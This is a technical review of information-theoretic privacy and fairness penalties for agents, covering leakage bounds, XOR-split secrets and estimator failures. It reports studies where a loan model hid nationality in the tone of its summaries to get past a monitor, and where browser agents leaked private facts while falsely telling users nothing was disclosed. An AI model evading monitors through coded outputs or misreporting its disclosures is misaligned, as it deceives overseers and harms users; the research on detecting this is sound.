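Each step has its own penalty weight λₜ. In practice, a few values were tried by hand, so the agents trained with information penalties rather than enforced limits.

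Setting a separate penalty for each step lets a developer protect particular steps, but the agent may reveal the protected information later. In one experiment, an agent moved a service centre to follow a customer, whose starting position depended on which protected group the customer belonged to. When only the first step carried a large penalty, the agent treated both groups alike at that step, but its next action revealed the group.

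The policy gives the probability of an action for each full input, but this observer doesn't see the input, so the program has to average over the other variables. Cundy and Ermon do this with a discriminator:

I(a;u) ≈ E[log p(u|a) − log p(u)]

In a continuous-control task, a discriminator that assumed bell curves put the leakage at zero while a more flexible estimator still found some.

The difference inside the brackets measures how much an action revealed. To reduce it, training can change that action, or change earlier actions so that the agent arrives in a state where it has less to reveal. Cundy and Ermon credit each earlier action according to how much more likely it made the state that followed. They compute this from a model of the environment, which they think developers will often have in high-stakes settings.

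They leave open whether I(aₜ;uₜ) has a gradient that needs no such model. The ordinary policy gradient seems to supply one. The program can treat the score as a penalty received at step t and average over sampled episodes. The environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. A model may still make the estimate less noisy.

Their own model-free gradient is for a better-informed observer. Write τₐ for all the actions in an episode, τᵤ for all the sensitive states and τₓ for all the other states. Adding a variable never lowers mutual information, so

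I(aₜ;uₜ) ≤ I(τₐ;uₜ) ≤ I(τₐ;τᵤ) ≤ I(τₐ,τₓ;τᵤ)

From left to right, the quantities describe an observer who sees one action, one who sees every action, one who tries to infer the sensitive variable at every step, and one who also sees the other states. Limiting the last quantity limits all of them. To reduce it, training uses a discriminator to score how revealing each whole episode was, then makes the actions in revealing episodes less probable.

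This bound can be too loose to guide training. For example, if an applicant's group influences their starting income at a bank but nothing after that, an observer who sees the incomes already knows whatever they reveal about the group. Every policy that ignores the group then incurs the same penalty, whether its approvals follow income closely or not at all. In a version of the service-centre task where the group kept influencing the customer's movements, training on this bound reduced the leakage only from about 0.45 to 0.35 nats.

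### Buying a VPN

In Cundy and Ermon's clearest experiment, an agent removes its need for a secret. A virtual assistant has ten steps in which to connect its owner to websites through one of four mirrors. It gets a reward of 1 for using the mirror that matches the owner's internet address and 0.5 for using any other. It can instead use a step to buy a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another computer. That step earns no reward, but afterwards every mirror gives a reward of 0.9.

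| Policy | Expected total reward | Leakage per action |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the matching mirror | 10 | 1.39 nats |
| Always use the same mirror, no VPN | 6.25 | 0 |
| Buy the VPN, then always use the same mirror | 8.1 | 0 |

The highest possible leakage is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, because there are four equally likely addresses. Without a penalty, the trained agent leaked 1.38 nats per action. With a penalty weight of 1 on every step, it leaked 0.0047 nats per action and learned the policy in the bottom row.

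A modest penalty removes the dependence completely here, unlike in the two-context problem, because the VPN makes all the mirrors equally good and using the address no longer increases the reward. But buying the VPN is only worthwhile if there are enough steps left to benefit from it. With only three steps in total, buying it would earn a reward of 1.8, less than the 1.875 from picking one mirror and sticking to it.

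### How differential privacy differs

Differential privacy is the best-known formal standard for protecting personal data. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one record in its input changes the log probability of any output by at most ε. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding noise.

Cundy and Ermon ran the VPN task with Wang and Hegde's 2019 differentially private version of Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action. At the highest noise level, the resulting policy leaked 0.11 nats and earned 7.5. Cundy and Ermon's own policy leaked less, at 0.004 nats, and earned more, at 8.10. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Wang and Hegde's algorithm protects the reward function used in training, not the owner's address. It shows only that noise is a poor way to hide a state variable, not that differential privacy protects people badly.

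The two standards also differ on rare cases, which barely affect an average such as mutual information. Suppose one user in a million has a certain illness, and the agent's action reveals it with certainty. The leakage is about 0.00002 bits, so the penalty is negligible at almost any weight, even though that user's illness is fully exposed. Differential privacy would forbid the policy, because it compares pairs of inputs regardless of how likely they are. For the same reason, an agent cannot improve its differential privacy guarantee by making sensitive situations rarer.

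### A secret split across two actions

Suppose an agent knows a secret bit U. Its first action A₁ is the flip of a fair coin, and its second is A₂ = A₁ XOR U. (XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ.) If the secret is 0, the two actions are the same, and if it is 1, they differ. Then

I(A₁;U) = 0, I(A₂;U) = 0, I(A₁,A₂;U) = 1 bit

Each action alone is a fair coin flip whatever the secret is, so a penalty on I(aₜ;uₜ) is zero at both steps, however large its weight. But an observer who records both actions learns the secret. Cundy and Ermon's guarantee holds for an observer who sees a single action, whereas websites and payment systems keep logs of many actions.

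This is worse than small hints that add up. If each action independently matches the secret 60% of the time, it reveals only 0.03 bits, but the majority of 50 actions gives the right answer 92% of the time. A developer can limit such hints by dividing a total budget among the steps, because actions that are independent given the secret can't together reveal more than the sum of what each reveals. Dividing the budget doesn't help with the XOR policy, and checking pairs of actions wouldn't be enough either. An agent could choose nine actions by coin flip and make the tenth the XOR of those nine and the secret, so that any nine of the ten would reveal nothing.

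What does work is to charge for each action given the ones before it:

I(A₁,A₂;U) = I(A₁;U) + I(A₂;U|A₁) = 0 + 1

Strouse and colleagues' penalty on actions does this if the state records the first action. A default policy that conditions on A₁ but not on the secret would give each value of A₂ probability 1/2, so the penalty for the agent's second action is one bit. In general, when the secret influences the world only through the agent's actions, the sum of the KL penalties against such a default over an episode is an upper bound on everything the episode reveals about the secret.

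Their penalty on states, however, has the same gap as Cundy and Ermon's. For example, an agent might enter a building by one of two doors at random, then leave by one of two exits, chosen by the XOR of the door and the goal. It uses every door and exit equally often under both goals, so no single location reveals anything about the goal, but the door and exit together reveal it.

An observer may also see only part of what happens, through unreliable sensors. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, maximise the uncertainty H(Z|Y) that remains about a secret Z after the observer has seen the full sequence of sensor readings Y, while keeping reward above a set level. This uncertainty isn't a sum of terms, one for each step, so standard reinforcement learning can't optimise it directly. They compute the probability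 of a sequence as a product of matrices, one for each reading, and differentiate the product. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, so they use a sample. The method needs a model of the environment, and they demonstrate it on a grid and a small graph.

They also show that memory helps an agent hide. In their example, the agent starts in a hub, where it can wait or leave. If it leaves, it lands at random in one of two rooms and stays there. A sensor in each room detects it half the time at each step, and the secret is whether it ends up in the first room. If the agent waits once and then leaves, the sensors have only one chance to detect it, and half a bit of uncertainty about the secret remains. An agent without memory has to leave the hub with the same probability at both steps, and by their formula it can preserve at most about 0.41 bits. The XOR agent also needs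 memory to recall its coin flip.

A secret can also leak through the combined outputs of several agents. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), researchers gave language-model agents separate pieces of data, none of which revealed a private attribute, and found that an attacker could infer the attribute by combining the agents' outputs. A survey, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), calls this outcome "the least addressed by per-step controls".

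Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain of agents in which each has a secret of its own and passes its output to the next. They penalize the mutual information between each agent's output and its own secret, and they derive a bound on what the final output reveals about all the secrets. If agent i leaks at most εᵢ, the bound for N agents is

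Σ 2^(N−i)·εᵢ

Five agents limited to 0.01 bits each could leak up to 0.31 bits together, and the earliest agents contribute the most to this bound. The bound doesn't apply to an observer who reads the messages between agents.

It also can't hold if the agents share an input, as agents working on the same request usually do. Suppose the first agent outputs its secret XOR a public coin flip, and the second agent XORs that output with the same coin flip. Neither output carries any information about that agent's own secret, so both penalties are zero, but the final output is the first agent's secret. This example satisfies Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's assumption that the secrets are independent of one another, so the public inputs would have to be unrelated as well.

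### Agents that leak through clicks and tool calls

Grid worlds and four-mirror puzzles are very different from the settings of today's agents, which browse the web with a user's emails and history in their context. Researchers have recently measured how much such agents reveal through their actions.

In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had browser agents learn a private fact on one website and then complete a task on another. In one scenario, an agent reads a membership list that shows the user's trade union, and later registers the user for a community event. The event site offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without one. Although the user had told the agent not to disclose personal details to any website, agents that had read the affiliation chose to register through the user's union in 90.3% of sessions.

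Shahriar and colleagues say that a side channel exists when the distribution of the recorded action O depends on the secret S, given the other information V available to the site, or I(O;S|V) > 0. To test for one, they compared agents that carried a secret with agents that had never seen it, which serve as the default policy. The agents without the secret chose the neutral option in 87.2% of sessions. Agents that carried the secret chose the neutral option in 31.2% and the option that matched the secret in 61.1%. Agents that carried a different secret chose that same matching option in only 1.2%, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result.

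The six models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Unlike the assistant that had to pay for a VPN, these agents could protect the secret without any sacrifice, since the neutral option always completed the task. Telling them to protect it wasn't enough. Agents leaked the fact in 56.7% of the sessions where they had written in their notes that they must not share it. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

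In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents a mixture of relevant and irrelevant personal details and ran them on Amazon and eBay. The agents, which used older OpenAI models, disclosed irrelevant facts five times as often through clicks, scrolling and navigation as through the text they typed. For example, an agent might search for glucose test strips without mentioning the user's divorce, then click on a filter for divorce party supplies. A filter that searches only an agent's text for private facts would miss most of these disclosures. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports that agents working with email and documents protect explicit identifiers, such as card numbers, far better than personal preferences.

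An observer can also learn more about a user by linking an agent's actions across tasks. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what an observer could infer from an agent's calls to outside services and the results, without seeing its conversation with the user. They created 1,000 synthetic users with 17 attributes each and had language models guess the attributes. The models were right 18.0% of the time without any calls, 26.3% with the calls from one task, and 32.8% with linked calls from travel, health, shopping and career tasks. The rise is moderate, and the models almost never recovered very specific identifiers. Still, a limit set for one task would understate what a platform that handles all four could learn.

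One remedy is to remove irrelevant facts before the agent starts, so that it has less to reveal. Roh and colleagues did this, and task success rose by up to 17.9%. Deletion works well there because someone has already labelled the facts the task needs, which nobody does in ordinary use. Another remedy is to have the agent fetch web resources on a fixed budget, whatever the user's private context, and choose among them locally. When Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, an attacker's score for reconstructing users' queries fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

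Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, come closest to training a language model with a leakage penalty. Their agents negotiate for a user, for instance over a rent, and earn

reward = U − λL

where U scores progress on the task and λ is 0.5. To measure L, a second language model that hasn't seen the user's private facts reads the reply and tries to reconstruct them, and a judge compares its guesses with the truth, giving more weight to the more damaging facts. After training, models with 8 billion parameters leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less per reply, and their scores on the task itself improved by up to 11 points.

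L measures only the information this reader can use, and the reader did not learn during training, so a more capable one might recover more. Huang and colleagues also measured leakage one reply at a time, reasoning that a single disclosure is enough to do harm. That is true when a reply states a user's maximum rent outright, but the agent would incur no penalty for a secret split across two replies, like the XOR bit.

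## Forbidden features, proxies and facts that never vary

A lender who tells a model not to use nationality might mean that nationality must not affect the decision (zero use), or that decisions must not carry information about nationality (zero leakage). As with the two lamps, a policy can fully meet either requirement while violating the other.

For example, applicants might have one of two equally common nationalities, U, and a permitted input, X, might record which of two banks holds their current account. Each bank serves 90% of one nationality and 10% of the other, and the policy approves everyone at one bank and no one at the other. Among applicants at the same bank, nationality doesn't affect the decision, A, so I(A;U|X) is zero. But the decision matches nationality for 90% of all applicants, so I(A;U) is 0.53 bits. The bank is a proxy for nationality, and a use penalty on I(A;U|X)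 leaves the policy free to rely on it.

In the opposite case, the action's dependence on nationality appears only once X is known. If X is a fair coin unrelated to nationality and the policy computes A = X XOR U, which is 1 only when X and U differ, then I(A;U) is zero but I(A;U|X) is 1 bit. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a website that advertises a software engineering job only to men with coding skills above a threshold and women with skills below it. Men and women see the advertisement equally often, but none of the women above the threshold do.

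A developer could penalize both quantities to catch both policies. The combined penalty would also apply to using any permitted input that correlates with nationality, even when there is a good reason to use it.

### What different definitions of fairness permit

Several criteria from research on fair machine learning each require some mutual information to be zero. Demographic parity requires I(A;U) = 0. Equalized odds requires I(A;U|Y) = 0, where Y is the true outcome, such as whether the applicant would repay. Conditional parity requires I(A;U|C) = 0, where C is the features that the overseer accepts as grounds for a decision.

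Counterfactual fairness means that, according to a causal model, the decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to another group and everything that group membership doesn't influence had stayed as it was. If nationality affects which banks will open an account for someone, the counterfactual applicant may have a different bank. Dutta and colleagues express counterfactual fairness as I(A;U|N) = 0, where N stands for the background factors that U does not influence.

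Three of these criteria give the following results, in bits, for the two policies above:

| Criterion | Policy that copies X | Policy that computes X XOR U |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.53 | 0 |
| Conditional parity, with X on the list | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the middle column assumes that nationality influences the choice of bank. If the two instead share a cause, such as the town where someone grew up, changing nationality alone would not change the bank, and the figure would be zero.

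The criteria also differ in how they treat features that are relevant to the decision. Suppose men score higher on a coding test, and the job requires coding. Demographic parity then pushes the employer to give the test less weight. When Dutta and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for departing from demographic parity, the weight on the relevant feature fell significantly. Cundy and Ermon's leakage penalty extends demographic parity to sequences of decisions, but they think it is unclear whether the extension makes sense as a notion of fairness.

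Equalized odds permits any difference between groups that the true outcomes justify. But it depends on the labels, so if they record biased hiring decisions, a model that reproduces them perfectly still passes. Conditional parity permits any difference that the listed features explain. American law contains similar exemptions, such as the Equal Pay Act's exemption for pay gaps between men and women that merit or seniority accounts for. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form has no exemptions.

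A use penalty is conditional parity that conditions on every permitted input. It therefore exempts any proxy among them, but it penalizes direct use of nationality even where that use is justified. For example, a lender might reasonably care whether an applicant's residence permit expires before the loan ends. Making the expiry date a permitted input lets the policy use it without penalty, while still penalizing anything else the policy takes from nationality.

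Leaving an input off the list can also prevent conditional parity from distinguishing a model that hires on ability from one that hires on gender. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, an aptitude test gives one point for ability, and a coding test gives the same point for ability but adds an unearned point for every man. One model hires on ability alone. Another subtracts the aptitude score from the coding score, which reveals gender, and hires the men. If only the coding score is on the list, the conditional parity measure gives both models half a bit. Half of the applicants score 1 on the coding test, and among them the able ones are all women and the others all men, so even a decision based only on ability reveals gender.

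Dutta and colleagues separate such cases by splitting the half bit into unique information, which is in the decision but not in the coding score, and synergistic information, which appears only when someone combines the two. Unique information about gender is zero for the model that hires on ability and half a bit for the model that hires men. A test for unique information never gives a false alarm, but it misses the job advertisement, where unique information is zero. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure computed from observed data alone can satisfy all six properties they want. Their own measure satisfies all six, but computing it requires the true causal model, which an overseer will seldom have.

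When the list includes both test scores, as it does under a use penalty, the measure is zero for both models. The two scores together determine gender, so the decision cannot reveal anything more about it.

### When a feature never varies on its own

The same thing happens whenever the permitted inputs determine the forbidden one. Suppose that in a lender's training data, every foreign applicant has a foreign phone number and nobody else does. Then X determines U, and I(A;U|X) is zero for every policy. A policy that reads the nationality field and one that reads the phone number take the same actions, so they receive the same reward and penalty. Their actions differ only after deployment, when a foreign applicant has a local number. The objective favours neither policy, so which one training produces depends on accidents such as which input is easier for the network to learn from.

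Statisticians call this an identification problem because the data can't determine which of two explanations is correct. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) points out that if one cause is a copy of another, conditional mutual information is necessarily zero, even when the copy strongly influences the effect. Even someone who knows which variables influence which can't learn from observation how a mechanism responds to combinations of inputs that never occur.

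The penalty weakens well before X determines U completely. For a policy that copies U outright, the penalty is H(U|X), the uncertainty about U that remains once X is known. This is 1 bit if X and U are independent, 0.47 bits if they match 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits if they match 99% of the time. The policy relies entirely on nationality in all three cases, but the penalty discourages this less when X is a stronger proxy in the training data.

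An inexact penalty can do better than the exact one here. InfoBot penalizes its agents for any information in the goal code, even if the state, which they can read without penalty, already supplies it. If nationality replaced the goal, the policy with the lowest penalty would read the phone number and leave the code empty. This works only in a network with separate routes for permitted and restricted inputs, whereas a language model receives the phone number and the nationality in the same prompt.

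### Varying one input at a time

The more general remedy is to intervene by having the training program replace the nationality in a loan file with a random one, leave everything else unchanged and compare the policy's action probabilities. In the edited files, U no longer depends on X, so I(A;U|X) is 1 bit for the policy that reads nationality and zero for the one that reads the phone number.

Janzing and colleagues build a general measure of causal strength on this idea. They cut the link from one cause to the effect, feed in an independent random value instead, and take the KL divergence between the original distribution and the new one. They require any such measure to be at least as large as the conditional mutual information, since only the link could have produced that dependence.

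The edited files need no reward labels, because the penalty compares actions with each other rather than with a right answer. Consistency training and audits that use matched pairs of applications already work in much the same way.

However, an edit changes only the inputs the developer thinks to change. A model that infers nationality from a name or a wire transfer will still do so after the program changes the nationality field. The policy that approves everyone at one bank also passes the test. The developer could edit names and banks too, but would again need a causal model to decide which inputs are only consequences of nationality and which are legitimate grounds for the decision.

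Edited files may also combine features in ways the policy has never seen. If no foreign applicant in the training data had a local phone number, the policy's reaction to a file with both may reflect unfamiliarity more than any settled use of nationality. A related problem affects channel capacity, the largest influence that any distribution of inputs could produce. It counts reactions to inputs that are rare or absent, and sparse data give poor estimates of it, so Janzing and colleagues prefer measures based on the inputs that actually occur. For oversight, channel capacity is arguably the better choice, because the concern is what a policy will do when inputs that occurred together in training no longer do. A model might also treat signs of editing as test cues and behave differently on edited files.

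### Facts about humans

Some facts can't be edited. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, discussed one such case in 2021. Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions, and human graders score the answers. The developers hope it learns to answer with the information it has. It might instead learn to give whatever answer a human would give, a strategy Christiano calls the instrumental policy. That strategy requires a good model of humans, so the developers could try to keep facts about humans away from the AI.

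Christiano, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, doubts that this would work, because anything people have made reveals something about how they think. The training answers also contain enough information for the AI to learn to translate its own picture of the world into human terms. Christiano worries more broadly about any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable learner.

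A commenter replied that the AI might be allowed to learn the facts as long as it could not act on them, and linked to a proposal along those lines. *policy restrictions and secret keeping ai* describes an agent restricted to policies with zero mutual information between its actions and a secret. Such an agent couldn't use a secret password even after watching someone type it. If the secret were an understanding of human psychology, the agent couldn't brainwash anyone.

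The discussion then turned to whether mutual information can do this job for facts about humans. Christiano's argument has five steps:

1. A design of this kind is a contest. The model computes some internal states, an adversary tries to extract the secret from them, and training changes the model until the adversary fails.
2. The adversary's failure is informative only if the adversary doesn't already know the secret.
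3. Mutual information meets that condition by treating the secret as a random variable that the adversary doesn't observe.
4. What humans are like is not such a variable. Nobody can run the whole training process in many worlds whose humans differ.
5. The developer would therefore have to train an adversary to answer questions about humans while somehow keeping it from learning the answers itself. Limiting its training time or computing power might achieve that, but the model could then learn the facts and easily obscure them from so weak an adversary.

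A variable that takes only one value has zero entropy, so its mutual information with any other variable is zero. A model could therefore use facts that never vary to choose every action and never incur a penalty.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is strongest for facts that are true of all people and pervade the training data. The step doesn't apply to facts that differ from person to person, such as a particular grader's taste, because a developer can vary those across training. The secret-keeping proposal may also avoid it, because its agent calculates mutual information over a prior, a probability distribution over imagined worlds, so the secret need not vary in reality. But someone has to choose those worlds, and the proposal itself shows how much depends on the choice.

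In one of its examples, the secret is a door's three-digit combination. In every imagined world, a burglar tries the numbers from 0 to 500, stops if the door opens, and gives up if the combination is higher. Whether the burglar gets in is then correlated with the combination, so the agent can't acknowledge a burglar in the house. Adding worlds where the burglar tries the numbers from 999 down to 501 removes the correlation and lets the agent react. In another example, the secret is the design of a superweapon, and most of the imagined worlds are two-dimensional. The agent then has to hide its knowledge of basic physics, because showing it would reveal that the world is not two-dimensional and so narrow down the design.

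According to the proposal, the agent could also get round the constraint with the XOR trick, by masking the password with coin flips that other people can see. The suggested repair is to require that the output carry no information about the secret even for someone who knows other things about the agent's input, which moves the constraint towards a use penalty. Most of these difficulties disappear if the developers generate the secret at random themselves. Doing so is in effect an intervention on the secret, and nobody can intervene in the same way on facts about human nature.

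Christiano was put off the whole approach mainly by other considerations, but remained interested in whether some version could work.

### A loan model that writes in code

In a Google DeepMind experiment, a forbidden feature got past a filter. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge artificial loan applications in two steps. The model first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any allusion to nationality in the summary. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone.

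To build a bias into the labels, the researchers marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. They then made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. A model that ignores nationality can match at most 70% of the labels, while one that uses it can match them all.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the same teacher was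 English, it wrote that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration".

In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of its words and conveyed it through tone, which suggests that the monitor did not cause this behavior. The researchers think the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training began.

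Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, repeated the task with a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Its decisions matched the biased labels about 90% of the time and the proper rule, based on income and expenses, 70% of the time. The researchers had first taught the model the code by spending 1,000 training steps rewarding a positive tone about Welsh applicants and a negative one about English applicants. The rerun therefore shows that a model can keep and use such a code while a monitor penalises mentions of nationality, but only the original experiment shows a model inventing one.

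Anwar and colleagues then gave the summaries to the trained model and to an untrained copy, and asked each to name the applicant's nationality. They were right 44% and 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Asked for the loan decision instead, both were right 88% of the time. Since nationality determined the label in this data, a decision that is right 88% of the time carries about 0.47 bits about nationality, and by the data processing inequality the summary must carry at least as much. A monitor that asked only about nationality would have found no usable information at all. (The code was open to any reader who asked the right question, so the steganographic gap, Anwar and colleagues' measure of hidden messages, wasn't positive.)

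The measures from earlier in this section give the following figures for the two obvious policies in this task:

| Policy | Labels matched | Leakage, I(A;U) | Use, given income and expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if income exceeds expenses | 70% | 0.12 bits | 0 |
| Accept if Welsh | 100% | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |

A leakage penalty, unlike a use penalty, would penalize even the proper rule, because Welsh applicants in this data are more likely to have money left over. Equalized odds doesn't help, because every policy satisfies it. The label and the nationality always agree, so once the label is known, the decision can't reveal anything more about nationality.

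Neither team trained its model with a use penalty on this task. A developer who did would have to apply the penalty to the summary, with the rest of the application held fixed. The decision step never receives the nationality, so its use of nationality is zero when the summary is held fixed. Nationality is a single word in the application, so the training program could run the model with "Welsh" and with "English" and use the average as the default policy. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so full use of nationality raises the average reward from 0.4 to 1.0. A penalty above about 0.68 per bit would make full use worse than none, although a finite penalty can still leave some use.

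Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive instead. Their method, MONA, trains each step only on its own reward, so a summary earns nothing for helping the later decision. The resulting model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score. Whether the method works depends on how the developer scores the summaries. When the researchers scored each one by letting a frozen model make the decision from it, the trained model again encoded nationality in the tone.

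### Restricting what the reward responds to

A policy has less incentive to use a feature if the reward doesn't depend on it. In training from human feedback, the reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It may learn to reward irrelevant features of the preferred responses, which the policy then learns to exploit.

Miao and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put an information bottleneck inside the reward model. An encoder turns each response into a random code, and the reward r depends only on the code. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a successor, gives the objective for each pair as

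log σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)) − β·[KL(code for x⁺ ‖ ψ) + KL(code for x⁻ ‖ ψ)]

The function σ turns the difference in reward into a predicted probability that people prefer x⁺, so the first part improves as the model predicts their choices better. The second part penalises the information in the codes, measured against a fixed distribution ψ, much as InfoBot penalises the information in its code. Miao and colleagues also use the space of codes to detect overoptimisation, where a policy gets ever higher scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

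This penalty applies to all the information the reward model takes from a response, not to a specific forbidden feature. It removes details that improve predictions of people's choices too little to justify the bits needed to encode them. That should help with accidental quirks of the training data, but not with a feature that does predict the labels. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices and takes few bits to encode, so the bottleneck is likely to keep it.

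The loan task is even worse. A reward model trained on those labels could predict them perfectly from one bit, the applicant's nationality. Whether income exceeds expenses also takes one bit to encode, but it gives only 0.12 bits of information about the label. Under a tight limit, the reward model would therefore keep nationality and discard the applicant's finances.

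## Estimating information during training

A training program has to measure information before it can penalize it, and it can seldom do so exactly for a neural policy. A leakage penalty needs p(u|a), the distribution of the protected variable u given the action a, after averaging over all the other inputs. Cundy and Ermon's VPN task had only four addresses and a handful of actions, so the program counted how often each address and action occurred together. Counting fails if the action is a 200-word email, because the same email hardly ever occurs twice.

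### A score that moves with the policy

For leakage, the score of an action a is log [p(u|a)/p(u)], where u is the secret. Unlike an ordinary reward, this score changes whenever the policy does. The training program can still treat it as a reward for one small update, because the resulting changes in the scores average out to zero: the probabilities p(u|a) add up to 1 over u for every action. After the update, however, the program needs new scores. Suppose a policy copies a secret coin flip nine times in ten, and the program has fitted its scores to that habit. The scores average 0.53 bits. If the policy then reports the wrong side nine times in ten, an observer can learn just as much, but the old scores average −2.0 bits. A program that penalizes leakage but refits its scores too slowly therefore rewards the policy for changing how it encodes the secret.

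### Why a low estimate can be wrong

Mutual information equals H(U) + E[log p(u|a)]. The usual estimate replaces the unknown p(u|a) with q(u|a), the guess of a discriminator trained on samples of the policy's behaviour:

E[log q(u|a)] + H(U) = I(A;U) − E[KL(p(·|a) ‖ q(·|a))]

The last term measures the discriminator's error and is never negative, so the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling noise. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) traces the bound to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov.

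A lower bound on information is safe to maximize, because the true value is at least as high, but minimizing it may not reduce the true value. The estimate falls if the policy reveals less, but also if it reveals the same amount in a form the discriminator can't decode, and training rewards both equally.

This happens in Cundy and Ermon's continuous-control task. The agent controls a particle on a plane while random forces disturb it, and earns more reward the closer it keeps the particle to the centre. At each step, the agent pushes the particle in one of four directions. One of the particle's two coordinates is secret, and the observer sees only the agent's pushes. The discriminator was a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, but for each push it could output only a bell curve over the secret coordinate, defined by a mean and a variance.

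Training brought the discriminator's estimate down to zero. Cundy and Ermon then measured the same behaviour with a kernel density estimator, which estimates a distribution from samples without assuming its shape. The leakage it measured began to rise in the later steps of the episode, as the distribution of the secret coordinate became less like a bell curve.

A simpler case shows how a discriminator can miss a leak completely. Suppose an agent pushes left when the coordinate is −1 or 1 and right when it is −2, 0 or 2, and each direction occurs half the time. Each push then reveals 1 bit about the coordinate. If −1 and 1 are equally common among left pushes, and right pushes occur at 0 three quarters of the time and at −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each, the coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both directions. A discriminator limited to bell curves therefore makes the same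 guess for both, and estimates that the pushes reveal no information. A larger network wouldn't help, because its guess would still be a bell curve. Cundy and Ermon suggest using a more flexible density model.

Their program also had to estimate H(U), by fitting a bell curve to the coordinate's overall distribution. Errors in this step raise the estimate, so the total was not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

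### What a new classifier can recover

Even a discriminator with a suitable form can lose track of the information during training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks on tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, from which a classifier predicted either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector. (The race labels were proxies based on dialect and location.)

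Gradient reversal trained the encoder to work against the adversary. In ordinary training, the adversary's error signal flows back into the encoder and makes the vectors more useful for predicting race. A gradient reversal layer between the two passes the vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the error signal by −λ on the way back, so the adversary learns to predict race while the encoder learns to make that harder.

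The adversary soon did little better than chance, which was 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. In the sentiment task, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, but the new classifier, with the same architecture and the same data, was right 56.0% of the time. On tweets that neither network had seen, it reached 59.7%. The other tasks gave similar results:

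| Task | Attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some information, especially about race. But an accuracy of 63.1% on a balanced attribute means that at least 0.05 bits remained, although the adversary's performance suggested that almost none did.

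The new classifier may have done better than the adversary because it had a fixed target, while the adversary was trained against an encoder that kept changing. A less likely explanation is that the encoder and the adversary had removed the information only from the tweets they trained on. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training and testing new classifiers entirely within the original training data, and these still beat chance by 8 to 14 percentage points.

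Strengthening the adversary helped only in some cases. Elazar and Goldberg gave it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, raised λ, and used several adversaries at once. Five adversaries cut the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but no setting worked best in every case or removed the attributes completely. With ten adversaries, the network couldn't learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted". Their networks were tiny by current standards, but the explanation doesn't depend on network size.

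### Upper bounds and contrastive estimates

An upper bound avoids this failure because reducing it to zero also reduces the information to zero. One such bound is the KL divergence from a chosen default distribution. But computing it for leakage requires p(a|u), the probability of the action given only the protected variable, which again means averaging over all the other inputs.

Cheng and colleagues propose another, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB):

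E over real pairs[log p(a|u)] − E over shuffled pairs[log p(a|u)]

A real pair contains an action and the value u that accompanied it, while a shuffled pair takes u from a different episode. If actions depend on U, they are more probable on average under their own value than under a random one. The difference in average log-probability is an upper bound on I(A;U), but it can be much larger than I(A;U). If a policy copies a secret bit perfectly, the action in some shuffled pairs has zero probability given u, so the bound is infinite although the policy leaks only 1 bit.

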